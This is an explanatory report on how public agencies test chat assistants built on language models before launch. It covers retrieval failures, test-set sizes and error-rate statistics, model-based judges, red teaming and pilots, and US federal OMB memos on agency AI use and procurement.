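# Pre-Launch Testing of Language Model Assistants by Public Agencies

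## How government assistants are built and how they can be tested before launch

Public agencies in several countries now offer chat assistants that answer questions about benefits, taxes, permits or court procedure in ordinary language. Some serve the public, others the agency's own staff. They run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. Such a program can write a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not the answer is correct. Demand for official chat tools is large. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI search tools handle government questions, cites more than 70 million interactions with the chatbots of the US tax, social security and disease control agencies. An official answer carries the agency's authority, and someone who acts on a wrong one can miss a deadline or lose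 a payment before anyone notices the error. Pre-launch testing is meant to find such errors before the public uses the tool.

Here, "assistant" means the finished tool, which consists of a model and its instructions, source documents and filters. An agency typically rents the model from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and everything specific to the agency is in the other parts.

### The path of one question

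Suppose a resident writes to a county's assistant: "My disabled parking permit ran out six weeks ago. Can I still renew it?" In January the county cut the renewal period from 60 days after expiry to 30, with an exception for people who were in hospital. The correct answer is that the resident must apply for a new permit unless they were in hospital.

An input filter first checks the question. The filter is a type of guardrail, which is any filter or instruction that blocks unsuitable questions or answers. It may look for insults, attempts to manipulate the system, or personal data that the agency does not want to store. It can miss unsuitable questions or block acceptable ones. For example, a rule that treats every sixteen-digit number as a payment card will block a resident's question if it includes a sixteen-digit permit number.

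These assistants usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer from them. In the common version, software splits the agency's pages into passages beforehand and converts each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the handful of passages whose numbers are closest. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) lists ways this can fail, including when no document answers the question and when the right document ranks just below the cutoff. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) also lists the stale index, such as a stored copy that still has the 60-day rule after the county changed its page in January.

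The model then receives the question, the passages and the system prompt, a standing set of instructions such as "answer only from the documents". Even with the right passage, it can leave out the hospital exception. It can also fill a gap with another county's rule from its training data. This error is called a hallucination, which is output presented as fact that is false or absent from the sources.

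An output filter checks the draft before the resident sees it. It may screen for offensive language, and in some designs a further model compares each statement with the retrieved passages. That comparison can't catch an error that comes from an outdated page. If retrieval delivered the old rule, the sources fully support "yes, you have 60 days" and the filter lets it through. The reply then appears on the screen, often with links, but a resident who reads "yes" may never open them. Real systems follow much the same order. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), for example, describes guardrails both before and after the model in the UK's GOV.UK Chat.

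Liu and colleagues measured where wrong answers come from. They gave ten models a web search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. They then reran every question a model got wrong, with search switched off and the correct page pasted in. In 72.1% of the failures, the model had answered without the right page, either because it had not searched (34.5%) or because its search had missed the page (37.6%). Once given the page, the models still got only 2.3% to 4.8% of their failed questions wrong, depending on the model. In the remaining failures, roughly a quarter, the search had found the right page but the model had still answered wrongly. These were early-2026 models searching the open web, so the exact shares will not carry over to a county with its own document store. But an agency that wants fewer wrong answers should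 probably check its retrieval before it looks for a better model.

### Testing the model and testing the assistant

A score for the model alone is therefore poor evidence of how the assistant will perform. In the same study, Mistral Large 3 answered 32.0% of the questions correctly without search and 55.3% with it. Knowing only that an assistant uses retrieval is also weak evidence, because the gain depends on the design. Across the ten models, the search tool raised accuracy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, while a simpler design with a single retrieval step raised it by less than one point compared with using no documents.

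An agency also cannot tell how well an assistant will follow its instructions just by reading them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Evrópuvefur, a government-funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, before its relaunch ahead of a referendum. Adding a list of trusted websites to the system prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to only 21%.

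The fullest public guide to testing these assistants is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It separates output testing, which treats the finished tool as a black box, from component testing, which isolates a part such as the retriever. Component tests are worth running even when the answers look fine, because an assistant can fetch irrelevant documents and still answer correctly by luck, but may get the next question wrong. To join the AI Verify Foundation's testing sandbox in Singapore, testing firms must be able to distinguish a test of the underlying model from a test of the application. This distinction matters more for agents, which change records as well as answer questions. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public services, concludes that procurement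 tests should use the environment in which the agent will work.

None of this has become a standard yet. Early in 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August, NIST released for comment *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft method for building customized tests of whole systems.

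### Test sets and the number of questions

The basic tool is a test set, a fixed list of questions with agreed correct answers. Testers put each question to the assistant and report the share it answers correctly. They can rerun the list after every change to the model, prompt or documents to check whether fixing one problem has caused another, but they will miss faults that the questions don't cover.

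Test results depend on where the questions come from. Models now write many of them, and their output needs checking. Two experts reviewed 4,354 machine-written candidates for the *CIVI* study, and 5.9% were dropped. Questions written from an agency's pages always have answers there, so they cannot show what the assistant does when no answer exists. To test that, IMDA points to KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency. It removes pieces of the knowledge base one at a time and records whether the system still tries to answer. Question lists borrowed from elsewhere are also risky. Average accuracy in *CIVI* fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, so a city learns little from a national test set.

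As for length, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and concedes that there is no magic number. The arithmetic shows what such lists buy. Suppose a share *p* of the assistant's answers is wrong, and testers draw *n* questions independently from those the public would ask. Each answer is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the test reveals at least one error with probability

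$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A test of 30 questions will find at least one error about 96% of the time if the assistant's error rate is 10%, but only about a quarter of the time if the error rate is 1%.

When a test of *n* questions finds no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which an error-free test would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an assistant makes no errors on 200 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which means up to 150 wrong answers a week on a service that receives 10,000 questions.

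| Questions asked | Chance of seeing an error if 10% of answers are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% | about 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | about 3% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | about 0.3% |

Real test sets tend to break the formula's assumptions. Ten questions that depend on the same page are closer to one question than to ten, so the effective *n* is smaller than the number of questions. Errors also cluster. If the assistant fails every question about a topic that makes up 5% of the traffic, 30 questions drawn at random will include none on that topic about 21% of the time. Drawing a separate sample for each topic that matters avoids this problem. The formula also assumes that markers recognise every error. If they catch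 only 70% of errors, the 96% above drops to 89%.

A test that does find errors still gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. An assistant that gets 90 of 100 questions right may have a true accuracy anywhere from about 83% to 94%. NIST has published a statistical framework for stating this kind of uncertainty, and its intended readers include people who buy AI systems.

### Marking the answers

Expert review finds errors that take knowledge of the field to spot. For the Icelandic service, five specialists produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The answers came from 287 questions that the system had answered twice, once from a curated archive and once from the open web. In 35% of the web answers they reviewed (65 of 187), the experts flagged at least one cited source, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency did not indicate whether its sources were sound, so a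 marker who scored only the text would have passed many of these answers. The experts flagged far fewer sources from the archive, whose articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and flagged those only for their age.

The drawback is that the process is slow, since that review took about eight weeks. Trained markers also cannot always decide. In a pilot evaluation of chat applications by NIST (2025), annotators judged whether a conversation had broken the application's rules, and in 111 of 741 judgments they said they could not tell.

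Testers who need to mark thousands of answers use a second model as judge, as *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) does for questions from UK citizens. The judge compares the assistant's answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria. IMDA warns that such judges can vary from run to run, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), a developer's account of one project, reports that automated scoring failed some good answers, apparently because their length differed from that of the reference. Even a small error rate in the judge can make its results misleading. If 5% of the answers are wrong and the judge catches them all, but also fails 5% of the good ones, nearly half of the answers it fails are good. IMDA recommends having experts mark a smaller sample and comparing their verdicts with the judge's.

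### Asking again, and asking differently

Most assistants choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. If an assistant gets the permit question wrong one time in five, a single try will miss the fault 80% of the time, while five tries will expose it 67% of the time. Rewording the question mainly tests the retriever, which may find different passages for a resident who types "parkin badge expired can i just renew". Princeton University researchers, in comments to NIST, argue that evaluations should measure reliability as well as accuracy. When money is short, IMDA suggests running the full list once and repeating only a targeted part, such as the borderline cases. Repeats do not add to *n* in the formulas above, and they cannot expose an assistant that gives the same wrong answer every time.

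### Misuse and attack

The resident with the expired permit used the tool as the county intended, so a wrong answer is a defect. Predictable misuse is use that falls outside the tool's intended purpose but that a competent tester would expect. It covers off-topic questions, harmful requests, and relying on answers for decisions the tool was not built for, such as a clerk refusing a permit because the assistant answered "no".

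Testers need a separate standard for misuse, because the right response to a harmful or off-topic request is to refuse it or refer the user elsewhere. An assistant that refused everything would meet that standard, so testers also have to count wrongful refusals. The informative test cases are requests near the boundary of what the assistant should handle. IMDA's example is a flight-booking tool that is asked to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket. Misplaced reliance is harder to test for, because testers can't detect it with a list of prompts and have to watch people work with the answers.

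In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to find its faults before the public does. (IMDA uses the term more broadly to include harmless probing.) It helps find faults that a fixed list of tests misses, particularly those that appear only after several turns of conversation. One successful attempt is enough to prove that a fault exists.

The success rate of attacks does not measure how often the public will see bad answers, because testers choose attacks they expect to work, rather than sampling at random, and adjust them after each reply. Even if 40 of 100 attacks succeed, fewer than 1% of the public may see a bad answer. The Government Digital Service argued in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that a typical user of its assistant is highly unlikely to see what a determined attacker can force out of it. Failed attacks do not set a reliable upper limit on the risk from later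 attackers either. After 500 failures, 3/*n* would give a ceiling of 0.6%, but the next attacker does not draw from the same 500 ideas and can keep trying. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300.

Pass marks for attack lists should therefore depend on the kind of unsafe response the assistant gave. IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, as having 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. Across the full set, that threshold would allow 80 unsafe responses. A single response that gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens is enough to require investigation, whatever the overall score.

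### Load, speed and pilots

An assistant that passes every content test can still fail under heavy use. A load test sends many simulated questions at once and records waiting times and failed requests, but does not check whether the answers are true. Safety measures can slow replies, because an output filter that needs the complete answer makes the user wait for it. The average response time of GOV.UK Chat rose to 10.7 seconds, which users found too slow, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of a press report.

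A pilot, a trial with a limited number of users for a limited time, exposes an assistant to questions that nobody on the team would have written. The NIST pilot evaluation gives some idea of how much that can change a verdict. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how seven applications from five organizations went through fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing, in which people used the tools for realistic tasks. NIST confusingly calls the fixed prompts "model testing", although they test applications. On a risk scale from 0 to 10, a travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 2.88 under red teaming and 2.36 in the field. A meal planner scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 on the same tests. A television guide did worst in the field, at 4.29. Each of these three applications therefore had its worst result in a different kind of test. The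 fixed-prompt scores are shaky because each list held only three to eight prompts, but an evaluator using a single method would have misjudged at least one of the three.

Pilots carry a risk that the other tests do not, because real people may act on the answers. A user's satisfaction also doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since someone who asks about a permit rule usually does not know the rule. The sampling formulas therefore apply only to answers that a knowledgeable person has checked. If a pilot collects 5,000 questions and staff find no errors in a random sample of 100 answers, the true error rate may still be as high as 3%. An upper limit of 0.06% would require checking all 5,000 answers and finding no errors.

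## What federal rules on agency use of AI require before launch

US federal agencies must test some of their AI before they use it. This requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets binding policy for federal agencies, issued it on April 3, 2025, and agencies were still working under it in late August 2026. The memo covers AI that agencies buy or build, although a companion memo governs the purchase itself. It binds only federal executive agencies, so it never applied to New York City's chatbot or the Alaska court system's assistant. It also gives the public no rights, so someone who loses a benefit because an untested assistant gave a wrong answer cannot invoke it against the agency.

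The testing duty applies only to what OMB calls high-impact AI. For other AI that agencies buy, OMB encourages testing "where practicable" but does not require it. Whether anyone has to test an assistant therefore depends mostly on how the agency classifies it.

### Which uses are high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of several protected interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, employment or critical government services, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB does not define "principal basis", even though a tool's classification can depend on it. A tool can be used in a very serious matter and still fall outside the definition if officials base their decision mainly on something else.

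OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Many, such as the movements of robots or the transport of hazardous chemicals, have little to do with chat tools. An assistant could plausibly fall under at least four of the 15: applications for critical federal services and benefits, the diagnosis and treatment of patients, the hiring and discipline of federal staff, and translation that directly informs an agency decision. But the presumption, like the definition, covers only AI that is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. According to a footnote, a tool can be part of the process in a listed field without being high-impact.

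Assistants that give the public information fit this scheme badly. Suppose a veteran asks one whether the deadline for a claim has passed, the assistant wrongly answers "yes", and the veteran never files. No official has made a decision, but the definition does not specify whose decisions count. One could therefore argue that the answer was the principal basis for the veteran's decision not to file and cut off access to a benefit. However, the list and the footnote refer to decisions by the agency. An agency that follows that narrower wording can leave a public assistant untested no matter how many people rely on it.

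Not all agencies take the narrow view. According to Government Executive (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classified a voice bot for its call centers as high-impact, and chatbots were common among both high-impact and lower-impact uses across government.

### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment.
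2. Complete an impact assessment, also before deployment.
3. Monitor the AI in use for poor performance and adverse effects.
4. Train the people who operate it and check that they can interpret its output.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

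Testing and the impact assessment are among the firmest requirements, since neither is qualified by a phrase such as "where appropriate". The written assessment covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, potential effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review it and note any concerns. A named official then signs to accept the risk. OMB wants that official to be at "the lowest appropriate level". This keeps the decision close to the people who know the service, but may also leave it with those who want to launch.

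Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the practices. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

### What the testing duty requires

OMB requires agencies to develop tests before deployment and plan how to reduce risks. The tests and plans must "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and agencies must also identify the benefits they expect. An agency that cannot see the source code, the model or the data must test in another way, such as by sending queries to the service and observing its outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

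Agencies usually have to use this fallback for assistants, because they rarely see inside the models they rent. An agency must still test the assistant if the vendor refuses to open up its model, since anyone with access to the finished tool can run a test set on it.

Of the two examples, querying the service directly gives better evidence. Staff test the assistant that the public will use, see every answer, and can keep their questions secret. An agency that sends its questions to the vendor may get back only a score. The vendor might run the questions on the bare model, without the agency's documents and filters, and could tune the next version to them. OMB encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained on the test data, but only in non-binding advice on procurement.

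OMB sets no pass mark or minimum number of questions for pre-launch tests. It lists manipulation by hostile users among the sources of AI risk but does not require red teaming. Suppose an assistant gets one answer in ten wrong. An agency that asked it ten questions would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors, and could truthfully report that it had tested the assistant. If the test did find errors, the agency would decide how many were acceptable. The closest the memo comes to a standard is a general instruction elsewhere that agencies must plan to suspend high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level" and must stop using it if they cannot properly mitigate the risk.

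Agencies do not have to publish the results of their pre-launch tests. They report through the use case inventory, the yearly public list of an agency's AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has only one field on pre-deployment testing, a multiple-choice question about whether the agency has done it. OMB requires an answer only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. A reader of the inventory therefore cannot learn how many questions the testers asked, who marked the answers or what share were wrong.

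This vagueness has a serious defence. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes the memo as an "intermediate instrument", a document that turns broad principles into tasks that very different agencies can carry out. The same rules have to cover software that detects invasive bullfrogs, a model that estimates veterans' risk of suicide, and a service chatbot, so a single pass mark would make no sense. OMB has one small technical office for thousands of uses, so it can check whether an agency followed a procedure far more easily than whether the AI works.

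That argument is a better reason for setting no pass mark than for requiring no disclosure. OMB could let each agency choose its own threshold and still require it to state the threshold, the number of test cases and the result. For comparison, Friedler and Selbst describe a different system in Canada, where federal departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score. Higher scores bring stricter procedures and more senior approval, and departments publish the completed assessments.

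### What the 2024 memo required

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo known as M-24-10 that OMB issued under the Biden administration in March 2024. The earlier memo had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, while the current one has only high-impact AI. Both memos use the "principal basis" condition and have the same fallback for agencies without access to the model. M-24-10 had more detailed requirements for testing and independent evaluation.

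| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | As close as possible to those of actual use, following best practice in the field and taking account of feedback from staff and customers | No rule beyond reflecting "expected real-world outcomes" |
| If results are poor | The agency should not use the AI unless tests show that it will deliver its benefits and that the agency has sufficiently mitigated the risks | No rule tied to test results, only the general instruction to stop if mitigation fails |
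| Independent review | A reviewer outside the development team examines the test results and the impact assessment, to ensure that the system works as intended | A reviewer outside the development team examines the impact assessment and notes concerns or gaps |
| Pilots | A recommended final stage of testing | Exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions |
| Testing after launch | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic, "where feasible" |

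The second row shows the largest loss. Under the 2024 text, a test could lead an agency to decide not to launch. OMB wrote "should" rather than "must", so the clause was not absolute, but the independent evaluation reinforced it. Now an agency complies simply by testing, because nothing in the testing paragraph makes the launch depend on the results. The independent reviewer may not see those results, since OMB no longer lists them among the documents to review.

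Friedler and Selbst find it more striking that a new administration with very different priorities kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventories and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices. They identify two main changes. The new memo shifts from individual rights towards general risk management, dropping the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to let people opt out. It also retreats from concern with equity and bias, words that no longer appear in it. Some deletions are hard to interpret because OMB also cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and the first memo may have contained detail simply to educate agencies that had never done this before.

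That reading could explain the loss of the advice on test conditions. It is less convincing for the clause on not using AI that tests poorly, because that clause stated a consequence rather than explaining a method. Friedler has a stake in the comparison because she contributed to the 2024 memo while working in the White House, but the two texts confirm the difference.

Friedler and Selbst trace the testing language in OMB's memos to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House paper from 2022 that Friedler helped write. The *Blueprint* called for both automated and manual testing, and required the AI to perform at least as well as the existing process, often a human one, before deployment. That minimum is close to a pass mark and works across agencies. A benefits office, for example, could compare its assistant with its own telephone staff. OMB left this minimum out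 of the testing paragraph in both memos.

### Ways out of the duty

The simplest way for an agency to avoid the minimum practices is to find that a use is not high-impact. If the use belongs to one of the 15 presumed categories, an official must send written notice of that finding to the agency's chief AI officer, the senior official who oversees the agency's AI and can reverse the finding at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons. Under the 2024 memo, only the chief AI officer could make such a finding, which required a documented risk assessment of the specific system and a report to OMB within 30 days.

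Agencies made this finding for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified it by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow. Friedler objected that AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it is hard to tell when AI has become the principal basis and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all.

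In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, endorsed a narrow reading of "high-impact" for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's advice that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating all hiring AI as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected to this part. A tool that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them will probably influence who gets the job, yet OPM's reading does not require anyone to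 test it.

The disagreement depends on whether the official's review is independent. OPM has a point that a recommendation an official has checked thoroughly is not the basis of the decision in the same way as one accepted unread. But people often defer to a machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias, which M-24-10 required agencies to counter through training. Watching staff use the tool with some wrong answers mixed in would show how far they defer. If an agency simply assumes that the review will be independent, it exempts itself from testing that could prove it wrong.

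Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The program must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it and the agency must track that certification centrally, people must be able to opt in or out with enough notice when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no limit on the number of users or months. The exemption makes sense because a pilot is itself a form of testing. But the only protections for people who act on an untested pilot's answers are the chief AI officer's certification and two conditions qualified by "when possible" and "where practicable".

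A chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify it again each year. The agency must publish a summary. Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified one at the Energy Department, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived independent review of the tool, but it had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Because the classification is so flexible, agencies have little reason to use the more difficult waiver process.

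The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and military command. Other policies govern these systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices altogether, while the Defense Department must follow them outside its national security systems but does not have to list its individual uses. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a June 2026 directive for closer partnerships between these agencies and AI companies. Outsiders will have difficulty learning how the agencies test the resulting tools.

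### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had more time to prepare than the one-year deadline suggests, because M-24-10 had required similar practices starting in December 2024. Their first attempts were uneven, and VA's work was apparently more careful than the Justice Department's. VA reported 145 rights- or safety-impacting uses and obtained extensions for almost all of them, but Friedler and Selbst found its assessments of the rest extensive and thoughtful. The Justice Department reported 140 such uses and took no extensions, but it entered "None" under key risks for every deployed use it had to assess, including a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

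Agencies' later plans for complying with M-25-21 also varied widely in how they handled high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. When the deadline came in April 2026, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their statements with their inventories. VA, which had the most to do, also reported the most, filling in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. VA wrote these entries itself, and they don't include the underlying test results.

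Other agencies had far fewer high-impact uses but had not always met all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department had two high-impact uses and gave no information on an appeal process for either. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes a further update from May 4, a month after the deadline. The Labor Department, by contrast, said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

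The Energy Department's changes are the most relevant to assistants. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had listed Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office software, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, as deployed high-impact uses. In April the department relabelled both as not high-impact, which exempted them from the testing requirement. The new label may well be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for an official decision. But the department made the change in the month of the deadline and did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

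The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not answered FedScoop or posted an update by the time of its report. Homeland Security, which had been through a long partial shutdown, later published an updated inventory. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that some Justice components had not completed the required assessments but described the work as in progress. FedScoop reported no penalty for any agency that missed the deadline.

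### What the inventories show about testing

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445, or 12%, as high-impact. In 2024, about 16% of uses were rights- or safety-impacting. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* breaks the figures down by agency, and the differences are too large to reflect risk alone. VA classed 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classed two of its 447.

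AI Analytics also counted the answers on testing. Of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for 45 and testing in progress for 82, and left the field blank for the other 318. A blank does not necessarily mean that the agency failed to test, because agencies have to answer only for deployed uses, and many of the 318 were still in development or on trial. The file also seems to predate VA's April update, since VA alone says it has complied for 90 uses, twice the total that the file shows as tested. Still, the count shows that people outside government could verify little about testing a year after OMB issued the memo.

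No separate count exists for chat tools because the inventory has no field that reliably identifies them, and OMB lets agencies report common commercial uses collectively unless they are high-impact. Its list of such uses includes drafting documents, summarizing reports and searching for agency information, which is most of what a staff assistant does. In April 2026, an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. An assistant can reach tens of thousands of federal workers without any public record of whether it was tested.

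Even the required entries are not always reliable. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. The process has improved since then, but not in every respect. Friedler told FedScoop that VA had described its safeguards for veterans in much more detail in 2024 than in 2025.

Detailed accounts of how agencies tested their assistants are therefore rare, and the well-documented cases are not a representative sample. Some come from agencies that chose to publish their own evaluations, and those agencies probably test more carefully than most. Others involve assistants that reporters or auditors examined because something had gone wrong. Readers cannot estimate from these cases how often government assistants fail or how many agencies launch them untested.

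## What federal procurement rules require of vendors

An agency that rents a model depends on the vendor for much of what it knows about the model, and it has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Two OMB memos and a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, set out what federal agencies should demand at that point. Together, these rules require vendors to provide a fair amount of documentation and to let agencies run tests, but they contain much less about which tests anyone has to run.

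### Which purchases M-25-22 covers

The main memo on buying AI is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. OMB issued it on the same day as M-25-21, which requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it. M-25-22 applies to contracts put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and to older contracts renewed or extended after that date. It does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research projects, or AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work for the government.

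M-25-22 also exempts ordinary commercial software with AI built in, under an exception that Congress wrote for products such as word processors. OMB tells agencies to check whether the product is widely available to the public rather than customized for government, and whether it has substantial uses that do not involve AI. A common word processor that suggests spelling corrections would probably be exempt, but the memo probably covers one that people use mainly for its AI.

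Whether M-25-22 covers an office assistant can depend on how the vendor sells it. If the vendor sells the assistant as a separate add-on to an office suite, AI is the add-on's primary purpose and M-25-22 should apply. If the vendor switches on the same assistant inside a suite that the agency already licenses, the agency can argue that it bought a common commercial product, even though the assistant would make the same mistakes.

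### Testing before and after the award

OMB says that agencies evaluating proposals "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" to learn what each can and cannot do. This applies whether or not the planned use is high-impact, so it fills part of the gap in M-25-21, which leaves testing of purchased AI for other uses optional. An agency buying a drafting assistant for its staff should at least try it before choosing it.

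The duty is still weak. An agency can decide that testing is not practicable, and an agency that does test may buy the product no matter how badly it performs. OMB also tied the duty to proposals, so it is less clear how the duty applies when an agency orders at a price GSA has already negotiated, such as the 40%-discounted price for Anthropic's Claude models that Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

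Tests run before the award show little about the finished assistant, because a bidder's product usually lacks the agency's documents, instructions and filters. To partly address this, OMB suggests that agencies ask, where practicable, for demonstrations that closely reflect real operating conditions, and that they consider building a test environment on their own networks. An agency would learn far more by loading a few hundred of its own pages into each bidder's product and asking its own questions than by watching a vendor's prepared demonstration.

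The rules for the contract are firmer. Its terms must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, OMB requires agencies to use test data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Vendors must provide the access and time needed for these evaluations.

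An agency may instead let the vendor run the tests, but it must monitor them closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". The contract must also describe the vendor's testing procedures, and it cannot stop the agency from sharing the methods or results internally. OMB's protection for sharing does not cover publication, so a contract can still keep the results from the public.

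Some of the most useful terms are only recommendations. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before they release a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also suggests that agencies consider asking for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Without such terms, a vendor could replace an assistant with a different version within a few months of the agency thoroughly testing it.

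### The documents M-26-04 requires

The second memo concerns language models specifically. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order contains two principles for models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
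- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

M-26-04 applies more broadly than M-25-22. It covers any language model an agency procures, however the agency uses it, and agencies must also request information about models inside other software. An office suite that M-25-22 does not cover can therefore fall under M-26-04. National security systems are exempt, and so are models that an agency obtains under a free open-source license, although OMB advises agencies to check these open-source models before use.

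Agencies must request four things from the vendor:

1. An acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product.
2. A model, system or data card, a document that often summarizes the training, the known risks and the model's benchmark scores.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

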